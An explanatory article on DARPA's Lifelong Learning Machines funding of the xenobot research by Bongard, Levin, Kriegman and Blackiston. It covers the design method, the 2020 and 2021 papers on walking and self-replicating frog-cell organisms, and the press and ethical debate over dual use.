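# DARPA funding of Josh Bongard's xenobot research and the public reaction to it

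## How a DARPA machine-learning program came to fund living robots, 2017 to 2019

Xenobots are clusters of living frog cells, up to about a millimetre wide, that researchers shape to move or do a simple task. The name comes from *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog whose embryos supply the cells. Four scientists in Vermont and Massachusetts announced the first ones in January 2020. They also used a broader term, computer-designed organisms, for living constructs whose shape comes from a computer search. One of their sponsors was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense.

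Josh Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, and Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, led the project. Sam Kriegman was Bongard's doctoral student, and Douglas Blackiston was a scientist in Levin's laboratory. The Tufts Daily (2020) reported that the Vermont pair did the computing and the Tufts pair did the biology. Bongard designs robots by letting simulated bodies evolve. Levin studies how groups of cells build and repair a body, partly by passing electrical signals to one another. Besides DARPA, Bongard's funders included the US Army Research Office and civilian bodies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), according to the biographies that the researchers posted in January 2020 under the heading *Team*.

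Military funding for a new kind of living thing raises the question of dual use, which means that research or technology can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. For example, a method that lets machines learn while operating might be used to steer a delivery van or a weapon. Privately funded research can be dual-use too, because the term refers to what people could do with the results.

### A program for machines that keep learning

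In March 2017, DARPA announced Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a four-year program to address a weakness in how engineers build machine-learning systems. They train a system on a large set of examples, freeze it, and put it to use. It then fails in situations its training did not cover, and training it on the new case can erase what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), program manager Hava Siegelmann complained that the only remedy was to take the system out of service and retrain it.

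L2M sought systems that would learn during use, apply old skills to new situations without losing them, and stay within limits they could not override. In *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, a talk at a DARPA summit in July 2018, Siegelmann (2018) described a car that gets better on snowy roads each time it drives on them, and a plane that learns to fly more efficiently and safely.

The program had two technical areas. Teams in the first were to build complete learning systems, along with ways to monitor them, limit how far they could adapt and intervene when necessary. Teams in the second were to study how living things learn and adapt, and whether the same principles could work in a machine. According to FedScoop's *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations like ‘biological systems’*, the call for proposals in this second area extended to lower animals and even organisms with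 no brain, on the grounds that they are simpler and still behave in remarkable ways. A laboratory that worked on tadpoles and flatworms could therefore apply to a machine-learning program.

On its program page, *L2M*, DARPA was open about the military need, explaining that Defense Department systems face unpredictable situations in which quick adaptation matters most. Drawing on the call, FedScoop listed supply chains, logistics and visual recognition as uses, since pulling these systems offline for reprogramming takes time and money and can disrupt a mission. Neither the stated need nor these uses involved living machines. L2M was also a broad program, supporting 30 groups by March 2019, according to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019).

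### From salamanders to frog cells

DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (May 2018) included Tufts among the teams it presented. The agency said the Tufts researchers were studying a regeneration mechanism seen in animals such as salamanders to create flexible robots that could alter their structure and function on the fly. Two months later, Siegelmann listed Levin's project under "somatic computation", meaning computation by body cells outside the nervous system, and gave its purposes as recovery from injury, flexible robots and adaptation to new environments. Both accounts treat animals as a model for building robots.

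In *What Bodies Think About*, a 2018 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Levin presented regeneration as a computational problem. A salamander's tissues have to hold some record of the correct shape, detect how the current shape differs from it, find a way to restore it, and stop when it is restored. A robot that could do the same would survive damage nobody had planned for. Levin thanked DARPA among other funders and listed "synthetic living machines" as one future direction, alongside regenerative medicine and new AI architectures.

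The same DARPA award did pay for robots of the kind the agency had described. Kriegman, Levin, Bongard and three others credited it in *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots* (2019), a study of soft robots that respond to damage by deforming what is left of their bodies until their existing controls work again. In his doctoral thesis, *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine* (2020), Kriegman reported that such a robot could recover some function even after losing all its limbs or being cut in half. The team built physical versions from silicone blocks. Kriegman also presented the frog-cell work in the thesis as a later step in this research, since living cells change and repair themselves without being engineered to.

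*Meet the Xenobots, Virtual Creatures Brought to Life* (Sokol, 2020), in the New York Times, describes how that step began. The DARPA project had brought the two laboratories together, and on a Skype call Kriegman showed a video of a simulated creature that looked like a squat table and walked by rocking between its front and back legs. The Vermont side said that no existing technology could build it. Blackiston thought it looked like a clump of cells and offered to make one, and people on the call laughed. He collected skin cells from frog embryos, let them stick together into a ball, and burned parts of the ball away until he had a figure the size of a fine grain of salt with the outline of Kriegman's walker. Two weeks later he showed the others a picture. Bongard told Sokol that both laboratories then began working on the project full time.

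All four researchers recall this in the Scientific American video *These Researchers Used AI to Design a Completely New ‘Animal Robot’*. Their account differs in small ways (Bongard remembers Blackiston's effort as taking a week) but agrees on the main point. Kriegman said the original plan was to put computer scientists and developmental biologists in one room, with some funding, to create AI systems and robots that borrowed from biology, "but there was nothing about building robots out of frog cells." DARPA's own description from May 2018, written before the controversy, supports his recollection. This support is useful because Kriegman was the student who had laughed off the idea, and he might be expected to remember it as a surprise.

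The exact date of the turn is uncertain. Blackiston told Scientific American that the collaboration began around 2017, which fits the program's schedule. FedScoop reported that proposals were due on 21 June 2017 and that work was expected to start on 1 November. DARPA did not publicly name the Tufts team until May 2018. Blackiston probably made the carved figure in 2018, because Bongard said the team needed another year or so after that to show that designs and organisms matched, and the researchers deposited their code in October 2019.

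### The design method and its test

*A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The researchers used two kinds of small simulated cube, one representing passive skin tissue and the other contracting heart muscle, and searched for bodies that would travel as far as possible in ten seconds. An evolutionary algorithm assembled the cubes at random into a population of bodies, tested each body in a physics simulation, and scored it by the distance it covered. The algorithm then replaced poor designs with randomly altered copies of better ones and repeated the cycle. The team ran this search 100 times from different random starts and kept the best design from each run.

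The team first simulated the bodies on dry land with finely tuned muscle timing, and the algorithm produced bounding designs that touched the ground only 52.7 percent of the time. Real clusters of frog cells never leave the bottom of the dish, so the researchers moved the simulation under water, added drag, and gave each muscle block a random timing so that a design could not succeed by relying on perfectly coordinated contractions. The new designs touched the ground 93.3 percent of the time.

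The researchers then applied two filters to the designs. For the robustness filter, they scrambled the timing of the muscle blocks again and ranked the designs by how well they kept moving. For the build filter, they removed shapes that a person could not make or that living tissue would not hold. Frog cells tend to close small gaps, so any notch had to be at least 100 micrometres wide, about 12 percent of the body's length. The team also rejected designs with more than 50 percent muscle, because muscle burns energy quickly and later versions might need the room for sensors or other parts.

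Biologists at Tufts then built the winning design by hand. They cut out tissue that would become heart muscle, placed it between two layers of future skin from other embryos, and let the layers heal together for an hour. They carved the result with surgical forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick. They had also injected the skin-donor embryos with a molecule that suppresses cilia, the beating hairs that let frog skin swim, so any movement would have to come from muscle pushing against the dish, as in the simulation.

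The main test used six organisms built to one design. The researchers filmed them the right way up in 27 ten-minute trials and compared their paths with those of the simulated design. The direction of travel matched the prediction more closely than chance would produce 1 time in 100. The researchers then turned the same organisms upside down for another 22 trials. The inverted organisms covered significantly less ground (P < 0.0001), as did the inverted simulation (P < 0.001). This suggests that the cells were not simply twitching their way across the dish, since orientation should then have made little difference.

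This is good evidence that the computed shape caused the movement, because the cells were the same in both positions. It covers only one design, however, and Kriegman and colleagues claimed success for "at least one". They tried the method on three other goals, with mixed results. In a real dish, groups of organisms gathered loose particles into piles, although nobody had selected them for it. Carrying an object in a pouch worked only in simulation, and the one living body they built with a suitable hole had no muscle.

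Later arguments about danger depend heavily on what these clusters were. They had the DNA of an ordinary frog. To suppress cilia, the team injected messenger RNA, which cells translate into protein for a time without any change to their genes, but the team designed only the clusters' shape. Blackiston told EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, that the team used "developmental biology tricks" to put cells in the right place and left the rest to self-assembly.

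The organisms were also short-lived. They lived on the yolk inside their own cells, for days or weeks according to Kriegman and colleagues and for about a week according to Sokol. The researchers considered this short life a safety feature, provided that nobody engineers the cells' metabolism to extend it. In a passage on future uses such as drug delivery and cleaning up waste, they also mentioned that someone might add a means of reproduction. The limits therefore applied to the organisms of 2020, not to everything the method could produce.

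Construction was slow as well. Bongard told Scientific American that Blackiston, though skilled, needed about four hours to build one xenobot. Sokol reported that Blackiston could try as many as 50 designs in a week. Fifty designs at four hours each would take 200 hours, more than there are in a week, so the weekly figure presumably covers simpler shapes or several bodies under way at once. At either rate, one person with forceps was the bottleneck. To remove it, Blackiston was considering 3-D cell printers, and Bongard hoped for a facility that could turn out millions of xenobots.

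### Who paid, and what the payment establishes

The acknowledgements of the 2020 paper list DARPA first, as sponsor of the research under Cooperative Agreement HR0011-18-2-0022, part of L2M. A disclaimer adds that the content does not necessarily reflect the government's position or policy and that readers should infer no official endorsement. The acknowledgements also list the Allen Discovery Center program of the Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group, the Microsoft co-founder's philanthropic venture, and two NSF programs, one on the behaviour of integrated cell systems and the other on soft robotics. The University of Vermont's computing centre supplied the processing time. *The First Living Robots*, Brown's article in the university's magazine that spring, also credits L2M and the NSF.

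The award was a cooperative agreement. Under US federal law, agencies use these agreements to support work for a public purpose while taking a substantial part in it, and use procurement contracts to buy things for their own use. *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots* had loosely called the same award a contract, but DARPA was not buying xenobots.

It is not clear how much DARPA paid Tufts, because the agency gave no sum when it announced the teams. Other L2M awards give a rough scale. SAM Daily's *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (2018) lists $1,066,830 for a first phase at SRI International, with an option for $1,097,750 more, and Georgia Tech (2018) announced a grant of up to $2 million that depended on milestones. DARPA said its L2M awards varied in size and duration, so the Tufts figure could be much higher or lower. The Allen money doesn't help in working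 out DARPA's share either, because the $10 million grant reported in Tufts Now's *Tufts Receives $10 Million to Study Life Sciences* (2016) went to Levin's whole centre, almost four years before the xenobot paper.

"Partly funded by DARPA" is therefore accurate, but it does not specify how large the agency's part was. The acknowledgement proves that military research money supported the work and that the researchers disclosed it in the paper itself. It does not establish whether DARPA asked for living robots, but the project description of May 2018 and Kriegman's recollection both suggest that it did not. The military could still have become interested later, even though the robots originated by accident. DARPA had paid for this research because it wanted machines that adapt to surprises, and a body that heals itself after a cut comes close to what the Tufts team had promised.

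## The first announcement and the first public questions, 2020

The four researchers published their results on 13 January 2020, and every practical use they proposed for xenobots was civilian. In the abstract, Kriegman and colleagues suggested that living machines could deliver drugs inside the human body and help clean up the environment. Later in the paper, they imagined xenobots made from a patient's own cells that would remove plaque from artery walls, identify cancer, or settle at the site of a disease and influence events there. Others might digest toxic waste or identify "molecules of interest" in places robots cannot reach.

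In *Team builds first living robots*, the University of Vermont's press release for the paper, Levin also suggested that xenobots could search for radioactive contamination and gather microplastic in the oceans. Bongard stressed that they would leave no litter, since after seven days they are "just dead skin cells". The list of proposed uses grew during the year. Levin told Grow, a magazine from the biotechnology company Ginkgo, that xenobots might collect cancer cells in the lymph nodes or reshape the inside of arthritic knees. Pastor mentioned colonising other planets in *Xenobots*, the written introduction to an interview with Bongard.

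Neither the paper nor the press release mentions a military use, but some of the proposals are dual-use because armies also want to find radioactive material or identify chemicals in places their robots cannot enter. Most sensors are dual-use too, so the overlap isn't evidence that anyone had a military version in mind.

These uses were all far beyond what the xenobots had done in the dish. To digest waste, the frog cells would have to make new proteins and signalling circuits, which Kriegman and colleagues thought would be easy to arrange. To do it on a large scale, xenobots might also need to reproduce, perhaps by splitting in two as some flatworms do. The researchers' public reassurances that year were mostly about unmodified cells, not the altered cells that the most ambitious cleanup proposals required.

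### Bongard on Science Friday

Four days after publication, Bongard discussed the work with Ira Flatow on US radio, in Science Friday's *Living Robots, Designed By Computer* (2020). He said the team had identified two potential applications, the first of them environmental. Machines that filter microplastics out of the sea are made of metal and plastic, which break down in salt water and add to the problem. Bongard proposed dropping very large swarms of biodegradable xenobots into waterways, where they would act like "little small sheepdogs" and herd the plastic into masses that boats could scoop up.

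Bongard did not get to the second application. Flatow said the plan reminded him of a Michael Crichton book in which swarms get out of control after their release. Bongard acknowledged "a lot of concern about this technology" and said the team wanted to proceed very carefully. He pointed out that the work involved no genetic engineering and that each xenobot, seen up close, was a collection of simple frog cells. He said xenobots might behave in unexpected ways but, unlike some genetically engineered organisms or weaponized viruses, were unlikely to get out of control. He described them as in some ways "safer than some of the alternatives".

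The point about genetic engineering answers one fear well, because a lost xenobot cannot spread an engineered gene in the wild if its cells have ordinary frog DNA. But Flatow had asked about swarms, and the danger of a swarm depends on its size and behavior. Since a xenobot's shape governs how it moves, knowing that its DNA is unmodified does little to help predict what thousands of them would do together in a river. Their short life and inability to reproduce, which Bongard had mentioned earlier in the interview, were better reasons for calm.

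The comparison with weaponized viruses was the only mention of weapons in the conversation. The comparison offered little reassurance, since people design such viruses to do harm. Bongard was explaining why an accident was unlikely, and Flatow did not ask whether someone could make a harmful xenobot on purpose.

Flatow asked whether the team could mix in other kinds of frog cell. Bongard said they were already working on it, and that future xenobots might have eyes, noses or chemical sensors, and eventually nerve tissue so that they could "act more intelligently". Flatow then asked when xenobots would become their own species. Bongard replied that the current ones were essentially frogs, and that US animal welfare rules covered them as such. If later versions looked less and less like frogs, he said, the researchers might have to work with regulators on new rules.

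This candid answer exposed a gap in oversight that already existed in 2020. Animal welfare rules restrict what a scientist may do to a frog. The team's methods were approved by Tufts's animal care and use committee, which reviews the treatment of laboratory animals. Its approval is good evidence that the researchers followed the rules for embryos, but it does not settle whether anyone should put a million xenobots in a river.

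Flatow also asked if the team could publish a cookbook for making xenobots. Bongard said the paper was meant to be one, at least for biologists, and hoped colleagues would find better ways to build them. For the dual-use problem, this openness means that anyone with the skill can copy the method, including people with bad intentions, but also that the military sponsor had no secret version of it. The printed paper carries the notice "Approved for public release; distribution is unlimited."

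DARPA does not come up in the transcript. Flatow did not ask who had paid for the research, and Bongard did not bring up the funding. The segment lasted about twelve minutes and ended when Flatow cut Bongard off in the middle of a story about a hollow design.

### How the press treated the sponsor

The paper attracted a lot of attention. Kriegman and colleagues report on the project's website that it made the Altmetric Top 100, a ranking of research by online attention, and that The Week named xenobots one of four big scientific breakthroughs of 2020, alongside the COVID-19 vaccine.

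Much of the early coverage drew on the press release, which mentions DARPA's program in half a sentence, next to the National Science Foundation, in a passage about how cells organise themselves into bodies. The release covers public fears in a separate section, headed "Future Shocks", with several quotations from Levin. "That fear is not unreasonable," he said, because people who interfere with complex systems they do not understand will get unintended consequences. He gave the example of an ant colony, whose shape and bridges nobody could predict by studying a single ant. He thought xenobots offered a way to learn how simple parts produce complex results, and so to deal with the unintended consequences people feared.

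Levin's argument about accidents has some force, since a researcher who can predict what a group of cells will do is less likely to be surprised by it. But that knowledge would not protect against deliberate misuse, because it would also help someone who wanted the cells to do damage.

Several outlets repeated Levin's remarks without mentioning DARPA. EarthSky's *Team builds the 1st living robots* (2020), published the day after the paper, reported that the scientists acknowledged possible ethical issues and quoted Levin at length. Scientific American's *World's First "Living Machine" Created Using Frog Cells and Artificial Intelligence*, republished from Live Science, mentioned the killer machines of the "Terminator" films before giving the same quotation. Kriegman told the reporter that nobody steers a xenobot from outside and that it is "almost like a wind-up toy". The Robot Report, a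 trade publication, named both funders.

CNN was more direct about the military connection. Its story, which the Texas television station KVIA ran as *Meet the xenobot*, reported that DARPA had partly funded the study and described the agency as one that oversees technology "for military use". The same sentence introduced the possible tasks for xenobots, but none of those listed was military. They were the familiar ones involving radioactive waste, microplastics, medicine and arteries. CNN then reported that the researchers saw no need for alarm, because the organisms live for little more than a week without extra nutrients and cannot reproduce or evolve.

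The New York Times article of April 2020 had the most original reporting of these stories. Sokol visited the Tufts laboratory and interviewed outside scientists, and he named DARPA once, in the origin story, as "the futuristic research wing" of the Defense Department. British readers got the same single mention when the Independent reprinted the article as Sokol, in *Is it a robot, is it a machine, is it an animal?*

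Readers of CNN, the Times or the Independent could learn that military money was involved. Neither CNN nor Sokol reported asking DARPA or the researchers what the agency hoped to gain. But *Not bot, not beast*, a January commentary in The Conversation, had already warned that people could use xenobots to hijack life functions for bad ends.

### The Andersons' objection and Levin's reply

Sokol also asked for the views of Susan and Michael Anderson, a married couple who specialise in machine ethics at the University of Connecticut and the University of Hartford. They wrote that "an uneducated public" might see xenobots as Frankenstein-like, but they were more concerned about how anyone would assess and regulate the xenobots' toxicity, life span, and hypothetical ability to reproduce one day. They also wanted applied ethicists to help create and develop xenobots alongside the scientists and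 engineers.

Sokol then gave Levin's defence. Levin said that he regularly consulted an ethicist at Harvard's Wyss Institute, and that research on frogs and their embryos already falls under ethical oversight. Sokol also reported the argument that treatment-resistant bacteria are currently more advanced and more dangerous than xenobots. Levin said that worrying about xenobots is "just nuts" in a world that already has natural and human-designed pathogens. It is unclear from the article whether he had read the Andersons' email, so he may have been answering a vaguer public fear.

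Levin's comparison is hard to fault as a judgement about priorities in 2020. Dangerous bacteria multiply and spread from person to person, while the xenobots of that year did neither. If the public can worry about only so much, pathogens deserve far more of its concern.

But the Andersons had asked who would check xenobots, and for what. They had not claimed that xenobots were more dangerous than bacteria. Pointing to something worse does not answer their question, and the comparison with pathogens even helps their case, because governments have special safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous ones. Ethical oversight of frog research does not answer it either, because those rules protect the animal, as Bongard's radio answer had shown.

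Toxicity testing is a good example of the kind of assessment the Andersons had in mind. Kriegman and colleagues based their hopes for drug delivery partly on the "nontoxicity" of xenobots, but the experiments in the body of their paper deal with movement, shape, particle handling and the healing of cuts. It is reasonable to assume that a small clump of frog skin is nontoxic, but that assumption would need testing in a version with added proteins for digesting waste.

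Levin's answer on the role of ethicists was better but incomplete. The ethicist he consulted was probably Jeantine Lunshof, a Harvard philosopher whom Grow described as working with him on the next phase of the project. The Andersons had asked for more than consultation, and none of the January paper's four authors was an ethicist. By November, Lunshof was writing with the researchers. In *Applications and ethics of computer-designed organisms*, Levin, Bongard and Lunshof (2020) argued that anyone who introduces living machines into the environment must consider their life span, potential to reproduce or mutate, and effects on other organisms. They expected future versions to live longer and to need a "kill switch", a built-in means of stopping them. They also warned that self-propagating machines would enter food chains unprepared for them.

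Two of the Andersons' three concerns, life span and reproduction, are on that list. Seven months after Sokol's article, Levin had signed a paper that treated these as matters for policy. This was consistent with his "just nuts" remark, which referred to the xenobots of the day, while the commentary concerned later ones. The Andersons had also been asking about later xenobots, at least with regard to reproduction.

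In Sokol's account of this exchange, neither side mentions the military, and the Andersons would have had the same questions about a xenobot paid for entirely by a charity.

### What the researchers said about DARPA

The researchers disclosed DARPA's support but said very little else about the agency. In the January paper, the press release, the Science Friday transcript, the Grow interview and the Times article, none of the four researchers explains what DARPA wanted from xenobots, describes a military use or rules one out. When Christina Agapakis asked Levin in Grow how his research had led to xenobots, he said he wanted a simple system for studying how cells cooperate and called Bongard "a very natural partner", but did not mention the DARPA project. She also asked about the ethics of manipulating life in this way, and he replied that the food industry already does as much to whole adult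 mammals.

The team came closest to discussing weapons in an answer on the project's website, which CNN quoted. The researchers wrote that, at the moment, it was difficult to see how an AI could create harmful organisms any more easily than "a talented biologist with bad intentions could". CNN used this to reassure readers that the AI was unlikely to have evil intentions of its own, but the quoted sentence is about whether the design software would help people who want to do harm.

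The website's answer is somewhat hard to reconcile with what Bongard told Flatow. He said that even a biologist would find it very difficult to arrange a thousand randomly beating heart cells into a body that moves smoothly, so the team had given the job to a computer. If software can find a walker that a talented biologist would miss, it might in principle find something harmful that the biologist would miss too. The answer was still plausible for the software of 2020, which could not search for a toxin or an infection.

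The part of the answer that CNN quoted also does not mention DARPA. An assurance about people with bad intentions does not cover a defence agency with a lawful interest in the results. However, the researchers' silence on DARPA is weak evidence about their views, because neither Flatow nor Agapakis asked them about it.

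## Self-replicating xenobots and the stronger public reaction, from November 2021

On 29 November 2021, the same four researchers announced that xenobots could make more xenobots. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021), they described clusters of frog cells that sweep loose cells into piles, some of which turn into moving clusters themselves. The coverage listed on the team's website, Computer Designed Organisms, extends well beyond the science press and includes the CBS Evening News, the BBC World Service, Stephen Colbert's late-night show and the satirical paper The Onion. The result also undercut an assurance the researchers had given in 2020.

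### How a xenobot makes another

Animals and plants reproduce by growing and then splitting, budding or giving birth. Kinematic self-replication means making copies by moving loose parts together, without growth. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a machine could in principle copy itself this way. Some molecules replicate this way, but nobody had seen clusters of cells do it.

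The xenobots of January 2020 walked using heart muscle. A later version, published in March 2021, swam using the skin's beating cilia, and when the researchers scattered small pellets in the dish, the xenobots pushed them into piles. In Science Friday's *Diving Into The Strange World Of Xenobots* (2021), Bongard recalled that the team then wondered what would happen if they replaced the pellets with loose skin cells, the change that led to self-replication.

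Kriegman and colleagues put 12 ball-shaped xenobots of about 3,000 cells each into a dish six centimetres wide with about 60,000 loose frog embryo stem cells and left them for 20 hours. The xenobots pushed some of the loose cells into piles, where the cells stuck together. Over five days, a pile of at least 50 cells could grow cilia and start to swim. The researchers then moved the largest offspring to a fresh dish of loose cells and repeated the process. Without xenobots, loose cells never formed offspring at any density the team tried, so drifting and stickiness alone do not explain the result.

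The ball-shaped xenobots replicated poorly. They produced one generation of offspring in four of five trials and two generations in the fifth. The xenobots in each generation were smaller and fewer than those in the last, until the offspring were too small to swim.

To postpone that end, the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, as they had for the 2020 walker, to look for a better parent shape. It put nine simulated copies of each candidate into a simulated dish and gave the swarm a score:

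f = s/p + g

Here g is the number of generations the swarm completed, s is the size of the largest pile at the end, and p is the size a pile needs to become an organism. The fraction gives partial credit for piles that fall short of that size, so the search can improve swarms before any copying occurs. For example, a swarm with no offspring whose largest pile reached 74 percent of the required size scores 0.74, more than one that built only smaller piles. The search often settled on a C shape, like the video-game character Pac-Man, with a narrow mouth that catches loose cells and carries them along.

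Blackiston carved C-shaped parents by hand. Three trials with them produced two, three and four generations, though a fungal infection cut the two-generation trial short. The average was 3, compared with 1.2 for spherical parents (P = 0.019). There were only eight trials in all, but the size of the first generation correlated closely with the number of generations that followed, which fits the idea that C-shaped parents do better because they build bigger piles at the start. Tufts Now reported at least five generations, one more than the paper's maximum, perhaps because its writer counted the hand-made parents.

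The offspring of C-shaped xenobots are ordinary balls, so they do not inherit the shape that helped their parents replicate. Levin told Grow in March 2022 that xenobots are not a true biological lineage because they lack "strong heredity". This is reassuring, since natural selection needs traits that pass from parent to offspring, and a line of xenobots has no obvious way to get better at copying itself.

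A xenobot neither grows nor divides, so it can copy itself only by using loose cells, which people have to supply. Without them, copying stops at once. For these experiments, the researchers pooled tissue from 30 embryos and separated the cells in a special salt solution. Even with a fresh supply each round, copying died out after four generations at most. When Grow asked whether copying could continue indefinitely, Levin said "we don't know". He thought the clusters might be running out of yolk and that feeding them might keep them going. Bongard added that supplying more loose cells had helped a bit, with diminishing returns.

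### The assurance of January 2020

Bongard had told Flatow in January 2020 that xenobots definitely could not reproduce on their own. This was literally true of the xenobots he was describing, and arguably of the later ones too, because they depend on people to supply loose cells. The later xenobots still had ordinary frog DNA. They differed from the earlier ones in having loose cells around them in the dish and in having cilia, which the team had suppressed in its main 2020 experiment.

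But the team had reason to think the limit was temporary. In its paper, published four days before the interview, it had suggested that future xenobots might need a means of reproduction. It had also described xenobots gathering particles into piles, the behaviour used in the 2021 experiment. Tufts Now wrote in November 2021 that the researchers "had been trying to find a way to lead them to replicate". It also quoted Levin's reply to people who had said xenobots were not organisms because they did not replicate: "Well, now they replicate."

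Tufts Now did not report when those attempts began, so there is no evidence that Bongard was hiding an experiment already under way. He had also spoken openly to Flatow about future xenobots with eyes and nerve tissue. His mistake was to offer a fact about that year's version as reassurance without adding that his own team was considering how to change it.

At least one article, The Blaze's *The world's first living robots — developed with AI and stem cells*, reminded readers that scientists had "insisted" in 2020 that xenobots could not reproduce. Readers who remembered that assurance could reasonably ask how long the new one, that xenobots need loose cells to reproduce, would last. The new assurance has better support, because the team tested what happens with and without the cells and published the result, but it applies to only one version of xenobots.

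The publicity made the contrast sharper than necessary. The paper uses "replication" for what xenobots do, which Bongard told Grow was "a little less controversial" than reproduction. But the University of Vermont announced "an entirely new form of biological reproduction" and wrote that new xenobots could build copies of themselves "again and again". Later in the same release, Kriegman said it was very hard to get the system to keep reproducing.

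Blackiston was blunter in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2022), an essay in which each researcher answered critics separately. He called the replication "a fragile process" that depends on the investigator adjusting it carefully. He complained about sensational headlines and said he had taken his name off several articles that misrepresented the findings. But he admitted that a scientist who works closely with the press is "both producing and selling the product", which can erode trust in the field. He is right about the headlines, although in this case journalists got the word "reproduction" from the university.

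### DARPA in the coverage

Neither university's release mentions DARPA, whereas Vermont's 2020 release had mentioned the agency's program in half a sentence. CNN did report the funding, in a story by Katie Hunt that the website Portside reposted as *World's First Living Robots Can Now Reproduce, Scientists Say*. Hunt first relayed the researchers' assurances that xenobots were confined to a laboratory and easy to extinguish. In the next sentence, she reported that DARPA, an agency that "oversees the development of technology for military use", had partly funded the research. She then quoted Bongard on the many things such cells might make possible.

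Hunt did not explain what DARPA had paid for, so her readers could not tell that the money came from a machine-learning program. The placement of her sentence about the funding made it easy to read as a qualification of the safety claims. Local outlets such as the television station KION ran the same passage.

Online posts show how some readers connected the DARPA funding to weapons, though they do not show what the wider public thought. The blog Wisdom Quarterly reprinted CNN's story as *Living robots reproduce* (Hunt, 2021) and added a line describing xenobots as funded by DARPA "for MILITARY use", words CNN had used about the agency's technology in general. On the discussion site dagblog, artappraiser (2021) called CNN's DARPA sentence the "scariest part" in a post titled *World's first living robots can now reproduce, scientists say*, and set a remark about the history of military medical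 ethics beside the researchers' assurances.

In *Scientists Create Self-Replicating Organic Robots in Defiance of All Common Sense*, on the entertainment site Pajiba, Nate Parker joked about the research but insisted that there were real concerns behind the jokes (Parker, 2021). The DARPA money made him uncomfortable, and he imagined xenobots that deliver poison to political opponents, or that eat a country's oil reserves when they were meant for oil spills. No xenobot has done anything like this. The oil example illustrates dual use, because a proposed cleanup tool would become a weapon if someone simply released it in a different place.

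Other writers were calmer. The blog post *Self Replicating Xenobots Funded by DARPA* said the funding implied that xenobots "may have unique military applications", yet rated them less dangerous than gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, though the blogger then wavered because the military was involved. Fanatical Futurist's *World's First Living Robots Made by AI Surprise Scientists by Spontaneously Reproducing* (2021) suggested that xenobots would fit well into DARPA's efforts to create living sensors. In a forum thread, *AI-Designed “Xenobots” Can Reproduce*, one reader asked how these cells differed from any other early frog cells, which is close to the objection developmental biologists were raising.

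All the guesses about military uses rest on the funding alone, which is weak evidence, given how the frog-cell work began.

### The researchers' answers about accidents

Besides giving interviews, all four researchers took part in a public webinar two days after publication. The Wyss Institute's *Xenobots 3.0* (2021) links to written answers to the questions they didn't have time for during the webinar.

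The researchers gave much the same answer everywhere about whether xenobots could escape. On Science Friday, Flatow asked Bongard whether they could go on developing in a pond. Bongard said they would not escape and grow out of control, because they stop replicating when nobody gives them loose frog skin cells. In *OK, what's up with these self-replicating 'living robots'?* (Benjamin, 2021), an interview with the magazine Dazed, Blackiston said xenobots would never replicate outside a petri dish unless a waterway was full of loose frog stem cells "in very high concentrations", and that frogs already shed living cells without causing trouble.

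Bongard told the Vermont newspaper Seven Days that xenobots were as unlikely to escape and take over the world as a skin biopsy, and that swallowing a few would do no harm. The biopsy is a good comparison for the risk of uncontrolled spread, since both are small pieces of tissue that soon die. The claim about swallowing is plausible, but the replication paper contains no test of it.

The researchers also pointed to oversight. The University of Vermont described xenobots as "vetted by federal, state and institutional ethics experts", which CNN shortened to "regulated by ethics experts". As in 2020, the approval Kriegman and colleagues documented was for the use of animals. Blackiston told Dazed that researchers need approval before they start and must follow rules on using and disposing of biological tissue. None of this is an assessment of what replicating xenobots might do outdoors, although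 Jeantine Lunshof, the team's ethicist, asked her colleagues about hazards if the material left the laboratory.

Bongard and Kriegman both defended making self-replicating xenobots. In the University of Vermont release, Bongard argued that there was a "moral imperative" to understand how people can control replication, whether to stop it or to increase it. He said that xenobots did not keep him awake at night, while the next pandemic, pollution and climate change were real risks. When Flatow asked him on Science Friday why anyone should make them, he acknowledged that people had very good reasons to be apprehensive, "particularly at the moment", and said that society is bad at slowing the spread of things like COVID and at speeding up the spread of useful things like vaccines. Kriegman gave a similar answer in an NPR interview, which the New York station WRVO carries under the title *It's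 not science fiction. Scientists have really made robots that reproduce*. He called xenobots "a safe platform" for studying replication but conceded that they were "not a useful technology yet".

The argument depends on whether lessons from xenobots apply to viruses. A virus uses a living cell's machinery, passes on its genes and evolves, while xenobots push cells into heaps and pass on nothing. These differences make xenobots safe to study but also a poor model of a pandemic. Some general lessons might transfer, such as how the supply of raw material limits spread, but the researchers did not show that any had.

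Kriegman and colleagues suggested that future machines might "become more useful as they spread", and they simulated a swarm that pushes wires and batteries together into working circuits while it copies itself. In the simulation, the number of lights switched on grew with the square of time, as long as the supply of loose cells also kept growing. A xenobot that needs people to feed it cells is easy to stop but can do little useful work far from a laboratory. Removing that dependence to make xenobots more useful would also remove the main argument that they are unlikely to escape.

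### Deliberate misuse and the sponsor

All these answers are about accidents or the value of the research, so they would not help against someone who set out to make something harmful. The team had addressed that possibility on its website, in the answer about a talented biologist with bad intentions that CNN quoted in January 2020. A blog at Indiana University quotes more of that answer, including the researchers' statement that, as the technology matures, "regulation of its use and misuse should be a high priority". This is stronger than the part CNN used because it accepts that misuse could become a real problem, but it does not specify who should regulate xenobots or what the rules should forbid.

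Neither the journalists nor the researchers returned to the subject in the interviews after the replication result, although Coghlan and Leins (2021) raised it in *Will self-replicating xenobots cure diseases, yield new bioweapons...?* within two weeks.

The team's only direct statement about DARPA from this period is in the acknowledgements of the 2021 paper, where Kriegman and colleagues say that DARPA supported the research under a cooperative agreement, evidently the same one as before. They also thank the Allen Discovery program and three university offices, but not the National Science Foundation, which had helped pay for the 2020 work. The statement does not cover what DARPA wanted from replicating xenobots or whether it had any say in the experiment.

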